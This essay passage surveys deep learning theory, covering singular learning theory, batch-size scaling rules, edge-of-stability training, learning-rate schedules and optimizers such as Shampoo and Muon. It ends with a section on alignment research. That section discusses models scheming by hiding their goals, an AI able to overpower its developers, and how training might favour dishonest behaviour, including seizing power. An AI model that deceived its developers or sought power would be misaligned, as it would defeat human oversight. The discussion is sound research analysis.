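f(x) = w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as f₁(x) = x, and f₂ is a huge table of random values. Near w = 1, the loss rises as the square of the distance, so f₁ has a coefficient of ½. Near w = 0, it rises only as the sixteenth power, so f₂ has a coefficient of 1/16. By this measure, the random table is simpler. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived because a network's weights are more like a program's source code than a dial between two fixed functions. They therefore think the coefficient may agree with a more general notion of simplicity in neural networks, but nobody has proved this.

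*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* attributes part of the dispute to a gap between what people want from the theory and what it currently offers. Foré suggests that Skalse should have stated this gap at the start and that the alternative in Skalse's post could count as part of singular learning theory.

Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The formulas become exact as n goes to infinity, but in a network with very many weights the error at realistic amounts of data could be enormous. The singularity also has to be exact. Suppose the loss is w₁²w₂² + 0.000001 · (w₁² + w₂²). The small second term makes this model regular, so its coefficient is 1 and its penalty at n = 1,000 should be about 6.9. But with so few examples that term hardly matters, and the free energy is about 2.1. The coefficient of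 1 becomes a good guide only with far more than a million examples. A defender of the theory can reply that the sampler works at finite n and would give a more useful estimate, closer to ½, but Watanabe's theorems would then no longer guarantee what that estimate means.

Even a perfect theory of the posterior would not establish what SGD does. Furman and Lau acknowledge in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) that Bayesian learning is the best understood way to train singular models. Lee and colleagues had found that in the kernel limit, gradient descent on all the layers generally gives a different result from Bayesian learning.

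Readers of Lawrence Chan's 2026 posts on deep learning theory debated whether singular learning theory explains why SGD generalizes. One thought it already had, since simple functions take up more of the space of weights and are easier to find. A defender of the theory disagreed, saying it shows that Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalize poorly, but doesn't explain why generalization happens. The defender thought that even this result would have saved earlier theorists years of confusion. Another reader added that the theory shows that networks strongly favour some solutions, but not why those solutions are good.

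The defender still expects Bayesian learning and SGD to differ less than they seem to, with the posterior probabilities of different regions largely determining where SGD tends to go. The toy model gives mixed evidence for this. SGD paused at the polygons that dominate the posterior, but the researchers never saw it move from the pentagon to the hexagon, where the posterior was concentrated.

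## Batch size, learning-rate schedules and optimizers

Optimization theory, unlike singular learning theory, studies the training steps themselves. It is older than deep learning and covers choices engineers must make for every run: the batch size, how the learning rate changes over time, and the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

### Learning rate and batch size

Larger batches let engineers spread the work over more processors. If they multiply the batch size by k, each pass over the data takes 1/k as many steps, so each step has to be larger. The first theoretical rule was to multiply the learning rate by √k, which keeps the variance of each step constant. If the gradients of single examples have variance Σ, a step with batch size B and learning rate η has variance η²Σ/B, so η must grow as √B. In 2014, Alex Krizhevsky mentioned this argument but multiplied the learning rate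 by k because that worked better, and wrote that he could not explain why theory and practice differed. According to *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017), his AlexNet was hard to train this way with batches above about 2,000 images because higher learning rates made training diverge.

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, made the linear rule standard. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in one hour with 256 processors and batches of 8,192 images, matching the accuracy of a 29-hour run with 8 processors and batches of 256. They multiplied the learning rate by 32 but raised it gradually over the first five passes through the data, a step called warmup, because the weights change too quickly at the start for the rule to hold. Beyond about 8,000 images per batch, accuracy fell quickly. *ImageNet Training in Minutes*, from the same year,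 describes linear scaling with warmup as the state of the art.

The same year, Stanisław Jastrzębski and others used a stochastic differential equation to derive the linear rule. The square-root argument had kept the noise constant in each step, but it should have kept the noise constant over a whole pass. A pass over n examples has n/B steps, so the total variance of its noise is (n/B) · η²Σ/B = nη²Σ/B². The movement along the average gradient is proportional to (n/B) · η. Both stay constant if η is proportional to B. Theory therefore gave the wrong rule at first and explained the right one only after it was known.

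For adaptive optimizers such as Adam, the square-root rule is correct. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a simple case in which noise dominates the gradient. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which in this case is the size of the noise and shrinks as 1/√B. Each step therefore has a variance of about η² at any batch size. A pass over the data has n/B steps, so η must grow as √B to keep the total variance constant. The movement along the average gradient then also stays constant, because dividing by the smaller noise supplies another factor of √B.

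The rule has other parts that a simple guess would probably miss. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, and at each step it retains a share β of the old average. When the batch size grows by a factor of k, 1 − β must also grow by k so that the averages still cover the same number of examples. With batches four times larger, the learning rate doubles, and the usual values of β change from 0.9 to 0.6 and from 0.999 to 0.996. With batches sixteen times larger, the first would become −0.6, but a share can't be negative, so the full rule cannot apply to an increase that large from the usual settings.

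Malladi and colleagues confirmed the rule in experiments on images and language, but Yang You and others had already found the square root by experiment in 2020 for LAMB, a variant of Adam. The derivation requires noisy gradients, and Malladi and colleagues show that no approximation of this kind exists when the noise is small. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) obtains the square-root rule in only one of the two limiting regimes it studies. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) warns that deriving a rule from the differential equation alone can lead to wrong conclusions. For example, an earlier rule for RMSprop, which is Adam without momentum, left the equation unchanged but changed its starting point.

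### The critical batch size

A scaling rule doesn't tell engineers when larger batches stop being worthwhile. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, predicted this from the noise in the gradient. Let G be the gradient of the true loss, H the matrix of second derivatives, and Σ now the covariance matrix of single-example gradients. To second order, a step with learning rate η changes the expected loss by

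−η|G|² + ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The term with tr(HΣ), the sum of the diagonal entries of HΣ, is the damage from noise. Minimizing over η gives

best η = η_max/(1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

and the loss reduction from the best step has the same form. For batches much smaller than the noise scale B_noise, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. For much larger batches, it achieves almost nothing. If the curvature is the same in every direction, the noise scale is simply tr(Σ)/|G|², the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Engineers can measure this at almost no cost while training with small batches.

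Averaged over a whole run, the theory gives a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, and the theory predicts that it is about equal to the noise scale.

| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the critical size | 11 × the minimum | 1.1 × the minimum |
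| The critical size | 2 × the minimum | 2 × the minimum |
| Ten times the critical size | 1.1 × the minimum | 11 × the minimum |

McCandlish and colleagues compared the simple noise scale with the results of full training runs at many batch sizes, on tasks that included classifying digits, modelling language and playing computer games. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a small autoencoder to more than 10 million observations for the game Dota 2, and the noise scale usually predicted it to within an order of magnitude. (For the full game of Dota, they had only a lower bound.) Errors of up to tenfold are large, but much smaller than the 500,000-fold variation in critical batch size across tasks.

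The formula also explains where the linear rule fails, because the best η grows in proportion to B only while B is well below the noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues measured a critical batch size of about 15,000 for ImageNet. With a noise scale of that size, increasing the batch from 256 to 8,192 images should raise the best learning rate 21-fold, instead of the 32-fold given by the linear rule. Goyal and colleagues found that their rule began to fail at roughly the larger of these batch sizes. For Adam, the best learning rate at first grew as B raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, depending on the task.

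OpenAI used measurements of the noise scale to guide its choice of batch size for GPT-3, according to its 2020 paper on the model. For the largest version, the batch size rose from 32,000 tokens at the start of training to 3.2 million. McCandlish and colleagues had expected, based on the theory, that the noise scale would grow during training as the gradient shrinks, and that it would depend on a model's size only through its loss.

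Later experiments on language models support both expectations. In 2024, Hanlin Zhang and others trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly on the size of the model. In 2025, William Merrill and others questioned the assumptions behind the noise scale and measured the critical batch size directly, by starting runs with different batch sizes from the same checkpoint. The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off, and the pattern was similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They matched the loss of an earlier 1-billion-weight model in 43% fewer steps by increasing the batch size during training.

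### Training at the edge of stability

The classical theory of gradient descent guarantees progress if the steps are small enough. Let S be the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. (S no longer stands for the number of steps.) If S never exceeds ℓ, each step lowers the loss by at least

η(2 − ηℓ)/2 · |∇L|²

which is positive only if ℓ is below 2/η, the same threshold above which gradient descent diverges on a quadratic loss.

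Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that this condition fails in ordinary networks. In their full-batch runs, where every step uses the whole training set, the sharpness settled at about 2/η while the loss kept falling over the long run. When they lowered the learning rate partway through, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new threshold.

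For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness was 6.3 at the start of training, so learning rates up to 0.32 would be safe by the classical rule. With extremely small steps, the sharpness rose to 2,227.6, so keeping the guarantee throughout training would require a learning rate below 0.0009. Cohen and colleagues call such rates completely unreasonable because training would be far too slow.

The quadratic calculation still predicts the value at which the sharpness stops rising. With the usual form of momentum, where each update keeps a share m of the previous one, the threshold is (2 + 2m)/η, or 3.8/η when m = 0.9. In experiments, the sharpness levelled off at the corresponding threshold for each momentum setting tested. Lei Wu and others had already reported in 2018 that the sharpness at the end of training was close to 2/η, and in 2020 Jastrzębski and others conjectured most of the pattern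 without testing it in full-batch training.

An explanation followed a year later, in *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022). A loss with two weights is enough to show the mechanism:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − ay, with a > 0

This is a valley in which x is the position across, y is the position along the floor, and the curvature across the valley is also y. Gradient descent gives

x ← (1 − ηy)x

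y ← y + η(a − ½x²)

While x is small, y increases, so the valley narrows. Once y exceeds 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. When x² exceeds 2a, y begins to fall, and once it is below 2/η, x shrinks and the cycle starts again. Damian and colleagues derive approximately the same equations for general networks by expanding the loss to third order, one order further than the classical analysis. A real network has many other directions in which the loss keeps falling. Damian and colleagues show that the network roughly follows the path gradient descent would take if it were confined to regions with a sharpness of at most 2/η.

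Their analysis covers only one unstable direction, but networks often have several at once, and the interactions can be chaotic. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, prove for a simple function why the final sharpness ends up just below 2/η. Cohen and Damian later joined forces to find a description that works for several directions in real networks. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) predicts the average path of the weights and ignores the individual oscillations. With one unstable direction, the average path follows

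dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at the threshold:

σ² = 2(∇S · (−∇L))/|∇S|²

In the valley, this gives σ² = 2a. The equation has no fitted constant. For a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 2/η = 200 after about 2,900 steps. From then on, the equation accurately predicted the size of the oscillations, and its general version stayed close to the actual weights. Versions for gradient descent and RMSprop also predicted the smoothed loss curves of several types of network.

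These are some of the most precise predictions in deep learning theory for networks that learn features, but their derivation is informal and relies on the experimental finding that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η. Nobody has explained why the sharpness rises. The flow takes more computation to calculate than training the network does, and it describes only full-batch training, which practitioners almost never use. With small batches, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the sharpness did not settle at any fixed value.

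The results also imply that the differential equations behind the batch-size rules can't be accurate at every batch size. Without noise, those equations reduce to gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which doesn't follow the path that training actually takes once a network reaches the edge of stability.

### Learning-rate schedules

Most developers lower the learning rate during training. For years the usual choice was a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate from its peak to near zero along half a cosine wave. More recent models, including MiniCPM in 2024, often keep the rate constant and then lower it towards zero over the last part of training, called the cooldown. The loss drops suddenly during the cooldown. Researchers found both schedules by experiment.

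Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared these loss curves with a bound that Aaron Defazio and others proved in 2023. The bound applies to SGD on convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere and have no separate valleys. Neural network losses are not convex, but the bound still had nearly the same shape as the loss curves of language models, including the sudden drop.

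With the best learning rate for each schedule, the excess loss after T steps is at most c · DG/√T, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution and G is now a limit on the size of the gradients. For 50,000 steps, c is about 3.5 with a constant rate, 2.2 if the rate falls to zero over the last 20% of training, and 2.0 if it falls in a straight line throughout training. With a constant rate, c grows slowly with T, roughly as √(ln T), and the cooldown removes this growth. The match depends on bounding the loss at the last step, because the more common bounds, on the best loss so far, don't have the same shape.

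D and G are unknown in practice, but they cancel when one compares schedules. This let Schaipp and colleagues use the theory to choose learning rates for Llama-type models with 124 and 210 million weights:

- They extended runs of 50,000 steps to 100,000 and 200,000. The theory recommended lowering the constant rate to 52.5% of its original value for the first extension and 37.5% for the second. This reduced the final loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the old rate, which would otherwise have taken about 6% or 7% more training.
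- They calculated how the best peak rate changes between schedules. Going from a 20% cooldown to a straight-line decay should multiply it by e^0.7, or about 2. A search with the 124-million-weight model agreed almost perfectly, and the loss fell from 2.9660 to 2.9535.

The gains and the models are small, but the theory gave specific numbers that the experiments could have refuted. The theory had also favoured straight-line decay of the learning rate earlier, and in 2023 Defazio and others found that this schedule did best on average across many tasks. In 2025, Shane Bergsma and others at Cerebras tested it on language models with up to 1.7 billion weights. A model with 610 million weights whose learning rate decayed in a straight line to zero reached a lower loss than one of the same size whose rate decayed to a tenth of its peak, although the second model trained on 2.5 times as much data.

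Schaipp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why convex theory works here. They also trained their language models with AdamW, while the theorem is about SGD. The bound does not account for the choice of optimizer, so it cannot be used to predict which one is best.

### Shampoo and Muon

Theory had little to do with Adam's success. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published the method in 2014 with a proof that it converges on convex problems. In 2018, Sashank Reddi and others found an error in the proof and constructed a simple convex problem on which Adam converges to the worst possible answer. They also proposed a corrected version, but most practitioners kept using the original.

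Shampoo owes much more to theory. Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer derived it in 2018 from AdaGrad, an earlier method with guarantees for convex problems. The full version of AdaGrad tracks how the gradients of every pair of weights vary together. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this would take a table of about 280 trillion numbers. Shampoo replaces it with two matrices of the same size as the weight matrix:

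A ← A + GGᵀ,  C ← C + GᵀG,  W ← W − ηA^(−1/4) G C^(−1/4)

Here G is the gradient of the weight matrix W. Gupta and others proved a convergence guarantee for Shampoo on convex problems, and engineers later made it fast enough for large networks. In 2024, a version of Shampoo won one of the two tracks of AlgoPerf, a public competition for training algorithms, and was 28% faster than the baseline.

Muon came from a simplification of Shampoo. Suppose A and C contain only the current gradient. One can write any matrix as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, the amounts by which G stretches different directions. Then

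(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UVᵀ

so the update keeps the directions of the gradient but makes every singular value 1. A direction with a singular value of 0.1 then moves the weights as much as one with a value of 10. In 2024, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed this out and suggested calculating UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications. Keller Jordan, working with them and others, added momentum, tuned the calculation by experiment and tried the method in a public contest to train a small GPT-2-type model as quickly as possible. It improved the record by a factor of 1.35. Theory thus supplied the form of the update, while the contest gave people a reason to believe in it.

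Large developers adopted Muon within a year. In February 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model with 16 billion weights using Muon and reported that it needed about half as much computation as AdamW. Moonshot first had to add weight decay and adjust the size of the updates for each matrix. That July, it used Muon again for Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, with 32 billion active for each token. For this model, it also added a limit on attention scores, which had grown out of control in an earlier test. Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion weights.

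Muon's advantage may depend on how well its competitors are tuned. When Kaiyue Wen and others at Stanford carefully tuned ten optimizers in 2025, Muon and similar methods were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

Simon and colleagues count theoretically motivated optimizers among the ways theory has begun to help practitioners, but list the success of Adam and Muon as unexplained. There are partial explanations. The central flow for RMSprop shows that the optimizer's oscillations steer the weights towards regions with lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. Bernstein and Newhouse describe Adam and Muon, without their running averages, as taking the steepest possible step under some limit on its size. If no single weight may move by more than η, the best step is η times the sign of each gradient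 entry, as in Adam. If the change to a matrix may not stretch any vector by more than η, the best step is η times UVᵀ, as in Muon. But the same derivation gives a different optimizer for every way of measuring the size of a step, and it doesn't predict which will train a transformer fastest.

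## What the record implies for alignment research

A better optimizer makes a network cheaper to train, but it does not let anyone predict what the network will do in situations its developers never tested. Alignment researchers need such predictions, and some expect them to come from a science of deep learning rather than from agent foundations.

### The tractability claim

NickGabs makes this comparison explicitly in *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*. Many people in agent foundations worry that alignment methods found by trial and error will stop working as AI systems become more capable. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses the phrase "sharp left turn" for the point at which a system's abilities outgrow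 the shallow habits that had kept it well behaved. NickGabs thinks a sharp left turn is fairly unlikely but worth preparing for, since it would make catastrophe much more likely.

Researchers cannot study future AI systems, so they must make assumptions about them. Each added assumption lets them prove or measure more, but makes their results less likely to apply. NickGabs thinks the assumption that future systems will resemble the language models of 2023 is too strong. NickGabs also thinks it is too weak to assume only that they will be agents, for instance that they will maximize the expected value of some utility function, because it is hard to control a system without knowing how it works. The assumption that they will be neural networks lies in between. NickGabs considers it even safer than assuming they will maximize a utility function, because researchers disagree about whether real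 AI systems will ever do that.

Researchers who assume that AI systems will be neural networks can also study inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained network to pursue the goal its developers trained it for. Many functions fit the same training data, and the one a network learns depends on the architecture, the data and gradient descent. NickGabs concedes that a science of deep learning cannot help anyone decide which utility function an AI system should have.

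One reader objected that an aligned neural network might later design a successor of a different kind, such as a hand-written search program. Human values would have to carry over to that successor too, and preventing the switch might be as hard as stopping AI development today. *Theory*, part of an online review of alignment research, lists seven papers on the related worry that interpretability assumes AI will keep running on today's kind of hardware and mathematics. The tractability claim is therefore strongest if powerful AI arrives soon, which is also when NickGabs thinks current research would be most valuable.

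The science that NickGabs has in mind is mostly experimental. In one example, the lottery ticket hypothesis, researchers trained an image network, deleted about four-fifths of its weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained those alone. The smaller network did about as well as the original. Nobody needed a generalization bound to discover this, so the vacuous bounds of learning theory only partly weaken NickGabs's case. But without a theory, nobody knows when an experimental regularity will fail. For example, Kaplan's rule for dividing computation between model size and data came from very clean curves, but it misled developers for two years.

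Another of NickGabs's examples is Michaud's theory that networks learn discrete skills, the most useful ones first. If this is right, a compact "core" of general intelligence should appear early in training, which would make a sudden late jump in ability unlikely. This conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a compact skill that builds on many others cannot appear before them. The theory also fits the corrected scaling exponents poorly. NickGabs calls such findings plausible hypotheses that other researchers dispute, and claims only that more research could probably settle them.

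*Thoughts on AGI safety from the top* starts from the question of how to study the safety of a technology that does not exist yet, and arrives at a similar plan. It favours combining deep learning theory with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks.

### What the UK AI Security Institute wants to predict

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project, which includes learning theory among its research areas. AISI's *Learning Theory* lists the predictions the institute would like to have, including when a model in training is likely to begin scheming (hiding its real goals from its developers) and which optimizers and architectures favour helpful behaviour over deception. The institute suggests looking for a measurable sign of a concealed goal and asks whether a scaling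 law could forecast the model size at which that sign would spike. It also asks whether researchers could build a "data distribution compiler", which would turn a description of the desired behaviour into a training set that produces it.

AISI acknowledges that theorists are far from this. It describes most explanations of failures on unfamiliar inputs as "post-hoc stories" and wants quantitative theories that could have predicted those failures. One example is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require "B is A". Its agenda also covers why some batch sizes and learning-rate schedules work better than others. Theorists have made real progress on batch sizes and schedules, but these topics are among the least related to deception.

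### The sceptical argument

The history of deep learning theory suggests an argument against the tractability claim:

1. Alignment requires predictions about systems that nobody has built yet, and some of these predictions must be right the first time.
2. Deep learning theory has mostly explained results that experimenters already had.
3. A theory with such a record cannot be trusted to make predictions of this kind.
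4. Deep learning theory has therefore not earned the name of a tractable alternative to agent foundations.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares argues that we need to be right the first time. Chan criticizes deep learning theory for explaining results after the fact instead of predicting them. Neither draws the conclusion. Soares thinks humanity should stop developing more capable AI and look for another way forward, while Chan wants more investment in theory.

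Soares compares testing an AI system to making a man mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. The townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour proves little. An AI system that could actually overpower its developers would likewise face a situation that no laboratory test reproduces. Only a new theory of its cognition could connect the tests to that situation.

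Even an excellent theory can fail outside the conditions in which it was tested. Newtonian mechanics passed many tests, and its formula for momentum is wrong by only 0.005% at 1% of the speed of light, but at 90% it gives less than half the true value. Before relativity, the only signs of a problem were a few small anomalies. Deep learning theory has had similar failures on a smaller scale. For instance, the neural tangent kernel failed to predict the accuracy of ordinary networks.

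Deep learning theorists have mostly explained results after they were observed, but they did predict some in advance, including the transfer of learning rates between networks of different widths and the approximate critical batch size. Engineers could check those predictions with a few training runs and correct any errors. These successes are good evidence that theory can guide engineering, but much weaker evidence that it can be trusted when there is no chance to correct a mistake.

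Soares has a further objection. He expects that even a successful theory would make AI systems more capable before it made them safe. The practical successes of deep learning theory fit this so far. Hyperparameter transfer and Muon reduce the cost of training powerful models, and nothing comparable has made those models easier to align. A reader replied with the example of the Wright brothers, who found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong, collected their own data and improved their gliders. Once they had a glider good enough to steer, they quickly solved the problem of steering. If AI is similar, some alignment problems will be easier to solve with more capable systems. But developers may not be able to recover from a failure with a powerful AI system the way the Wrights recovered from crashes.

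### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues make the fullest case that a theory of deep learning is on its way. They call it learning mechanics because, like statistical mechanics, it would describe the average behaviour of a system with many interacting parts. They cite five kinds of evidence: solvable models, useful limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of hyperparameters, and universal phenomena, which are behaviours shared by very different networks.

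The universal phenomena matter most for systems that nobody has built yet. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models. If networks converge because natural data have a common structure, a theory developed on today's networks is more likely to apply to later ones. But Simon and colleagues also cite a 2026 result that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

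They say the finished theory should start from first principles, make quantitative predictions that experimenters can test, and have clearly stated limits. It should also have practical uses, including reducing hyperparameter tuning, providing tools for designing datasets, and giving AI safety rigorous foundations. They expect it to help with safety by giving regulators a clearer description of the technology and interpretability researchers a firmer basis for their assumptions. Those researchers often assume, for example, that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. With a theory of training, they could determine when this is true.

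Some sceptics complain that decades of work have produced no theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning became successful only recently, that the field is now much larger, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. This explains the lack of a theory but does not show that one will come in time. They expect theorists to solve their list of ten open problems within the next decade. NickGabs's argument for theory is strongest if powerful AI arrives soon, so the two cases depend on different timelines.

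Others object that the systems theorists understand are primitive compared with large language models. Simon and colleagues reply that "local theories" of single parts, such as the scaling of hyperparameters, are already useful without a theory of the whole. They are useful for engineering, but for alignment someone would still have to show that a local theory covers the part of the system that makes it dangerous.

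Another objection is that AI systems will work out the theory themselves. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to stay involved for some time, and add that people need a theory they can understand to oversee AI at all. Chan finds this reply the weakest, largely because he disagrees with them about how useful the existing work is.

### Chan's review

In *Quick paper review*, Chan judges that Simon and colleagues argue more convincingly that some theory exists than that it is useful or broad. He thinks that, apart from hyperparameter scaling, learning mechanics has mainly been used to develop more learning mechanics, which then explains phenomena people already knew about.

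His objection about scope matters more for alignment. Researchers in learning mechanics do not try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so the field could not become a rigorous tool for auditing that network. Simon and colleagues largely accept this division of labour. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology, and they hope each level will support the next. That hope is reasonable, but physics helped doctors diagnose patients only after biologists and physicians had done a great deal of work of their own.

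Chan judges the older theory much more harshly, but his criticism is narrower than his titles suggest. In *The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, he explains that he means only the work on generalization bounds. A successful explanation of generalization would have to depend on the data and the training algorithm much more closely than the spectral bounds do, and nearly a decade later he still sees no such result.

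### Physics before the Standard Model

In a comment on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Dmitry Vaintrob replied to Chan with a thought experiment about people who fear that the Sun will destroy the Earth and know only the physics of the early twentieth century. They would have rough idealizations, such as treating a star as a perfectly black body that glows, and puzzling observations that did not fit them, such as spectral lines. They could solve a few small systems, such as the hydrogen atom, and would know some limits in which the physics becomes simpler. They would also have a few crude instruments. None of this would explain the Sun, but physicists eventually built the Standard Model, their theory of elementary particles, by improving on pieces like these.

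Vaintrob thinks deep learning theory is at a similar stage. Its solvable systems include small networks that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic), its limiting cases include infinitely wide networks, and its instruments include sparse autoencoders. He thinks critics who judge the whole field by how little it explains treat very different components as one thing.

Chan answered that physicists of the 1930s already knew a great deal about the Sun. In 1925, Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin worked out the composition of its atmosphere from its spectrum. Four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than the helium nucleus they can form, and in the 1920s Arthur Eddington argued that the Sun's energy came from this lost mass. The table shows Chan's comparison of what physicists knew about the Sun in the 1930s with deep learning theory in 2026.

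| Knowledge of the Sun by the 1930s | Counterpart in deep learning theory |
|---|---|
| What it is made of | very rudimentary |
| Where its energy comes from | very rudimentary |
| How the mass, brightness and temperature of stars are related | scaling laws |
| Two possible end states, white dwarf and neutron star | perhaps the infinite-width and infinite-depth limits |
| How long stars last | how well deep learning works in practice |

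The first two rows correspond to the mechanism by which SGD produces capable systems. Chan thinks the better comparison is with Lord Kelvin, who calculated in the nineteenth century that the Sun was about 20 million years old, far too young to fit the fossil record. Kelvin knew nothing of radioactivity, relativity or quantum mechanics, and no amount of further work on classical physics would have corrected his answer. Chan therefore asks anyone proposing an ambitious theory of deep learning to name the new insight that separates it from pre-2019 learning theory, or else to win over sceptics with interesting experiments.

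Vaintrob's candidate was mean-field theory, which, unlike the neural tangent kernel, does not start from fixed features. He also reported that his unpublished work with Kaarel Hänni shows that mean-field theory can explain how a network generalizes from a manageable number of examples whenever a small circuit could do the task. So far, the result covers only Bayesian learning, and it does not guarantee that training finds that circuit.

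The comparison with physics justifies patience, but it doesn't tell us how long to wait and could be used to excuse almost any young theory. Chan's test is more useful because a theory can fail it. Mean-field theory has passed at least in part, since its new ingredient, feature learning at infinite width, led to μP.

Partly because of this exchange, Chan reread the literature, and three days after his review he wrote that he had perhaps been too harsh. He had thought of μP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang. He now saw that Yang had built on the theory of signal propagation, a research tradition that had made cumulative progress and falsifiable predictions that later proved correct. He now recommends this work first to mathematically inclined students who ask him what to study.

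Chan retracted only part of his criticism. He still thinks it is far from established that a theory will explain why SGD generalizes, why certain architectures work or which features a network learns. He also thinks the mean-field work does not address the puzzles raised by the random-label experiment and by Nagarajan and Kolter.

### Whether the missing structure is in the data

Another reader of *Quick paper review* drew an optimistic conclusion from the theory's failures. The reader argued that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about the best language models, the complexity must lie elsewhere, presumably in the data. They compared this to neuroscience, where someone who understands single neurons well can tell how much of a brain's complexity lies inside its cells and how much in their connections.

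Chan replied that theory in 2016 also had plenty of sophisticated mathematics, and that the random-label experiment had already shown an explanation of generalization must refer to what the network is learning. He also doubts that the mathematics was necessary, because toy models of superposition are much simpler yet led to sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading AI company uses in production. Finally, if theories of learning have not been useful, he sees no reason to expect more from a theory of data.

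The reader had also argued from the no-free-lunch theorems that success must reflect some structure in the data, because no learner does better than others when averaged over all possible problems. Chan pointed out that success must equally reflect the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data.

Chan is right that the failure of one kind of theory does not show that another will succeed. But Cagnetta, Barkeshli and their colleagues provide separate evidence that data matters by showing that scaling exponents depend on it. Simon and colleagues want both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it, which fits these results better than choosing one.

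### Average loss and particular behaviour

Most of the successful predictions in deep learning theory concern averages, such as the loss over a large test set, but a dangerous change in behaviour may hardly affect an average. Suppose a model's honesty depends on one token in a million, and the honest token is the correct one. If one model gives that token a probability of 99% and an otherwise identical model gives it 1%, their losses on the token differ by ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, and their average losses differ by about 0.0000046. The two published fits to Hoffmann's data give values for Chinchilla's loss that differ by 0.03, which is more than 6,000 times as much. Even an extremely accurate forecast of the loss could therefore fail to distinguish the two models.

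*You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on alignment and training data, uses singular learning theory to explain how a model might learn the wrong behaviour. A Bayesian learner can trade accuracy for simplicity, as with the pentagon and the hexagon. The paper argues that many training sets may therefore lead models to learn simplistic and dangerous alternatives to what developers want.

The free-energy formula shows how this could work in the example above. Suppose the honest solution's learning coefficient is higher by 100. After n tokens, its better fit lowers its free energy by 0.0000046n, while its extra complexity raises it by 100 ln n. Bayesian learning favors the dishonest solution until n reaches about 430 million. If the deciding token is a thousand times rarer, the switch comes at about 590 billion. If the situation never occurs in training, as with a real opportunity to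 seize power, no amount of data will cause the switch. Alignment researchers need this kind of prediction, but it doesn't necessarily hold for SGD.

Predictions of average behaviour are also a weak basis for safety guarantees. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to worst-case bounds, which is sensible given the history of vacuous bounds. But AISI warns that a safety argument based on average behaviour gives little assurance if an attacker can choose the inputs. Even without an attacker, a system that is dishonest in one in a million decisions would be dishonest about ten times a day if it made ten million decisions daily.

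μP has little direct bearing on any of this. When a reader remarked that it only keeps the signals in a network at a stable size, Chan agreed that it is probably not relevant to safety by itself. He mentions it because it shows that theory can produce something useful, and because it may discourage people from using the neural tangent kernel as their model of a network. It could also help indirectly if consistent scaling made experiments on small models a better guide to large ones. But if Ghosh and colleagues are right, learning rates transfer because they depend on what small and large models have in common, and new and possibly dangerous abilities might well come from what small models lack.

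Some research addresses particular behaviours, but so far mostly in small models. Wang and Murfet's work on choosing between two bracket-matching algorithms is closer to what AISI wants than any forecast of the loss. So are the methods that trace a model's predictions to its training examples. Someone who doubts that theory helps safety could reasonably ask to see the same control over a large model's honesty.

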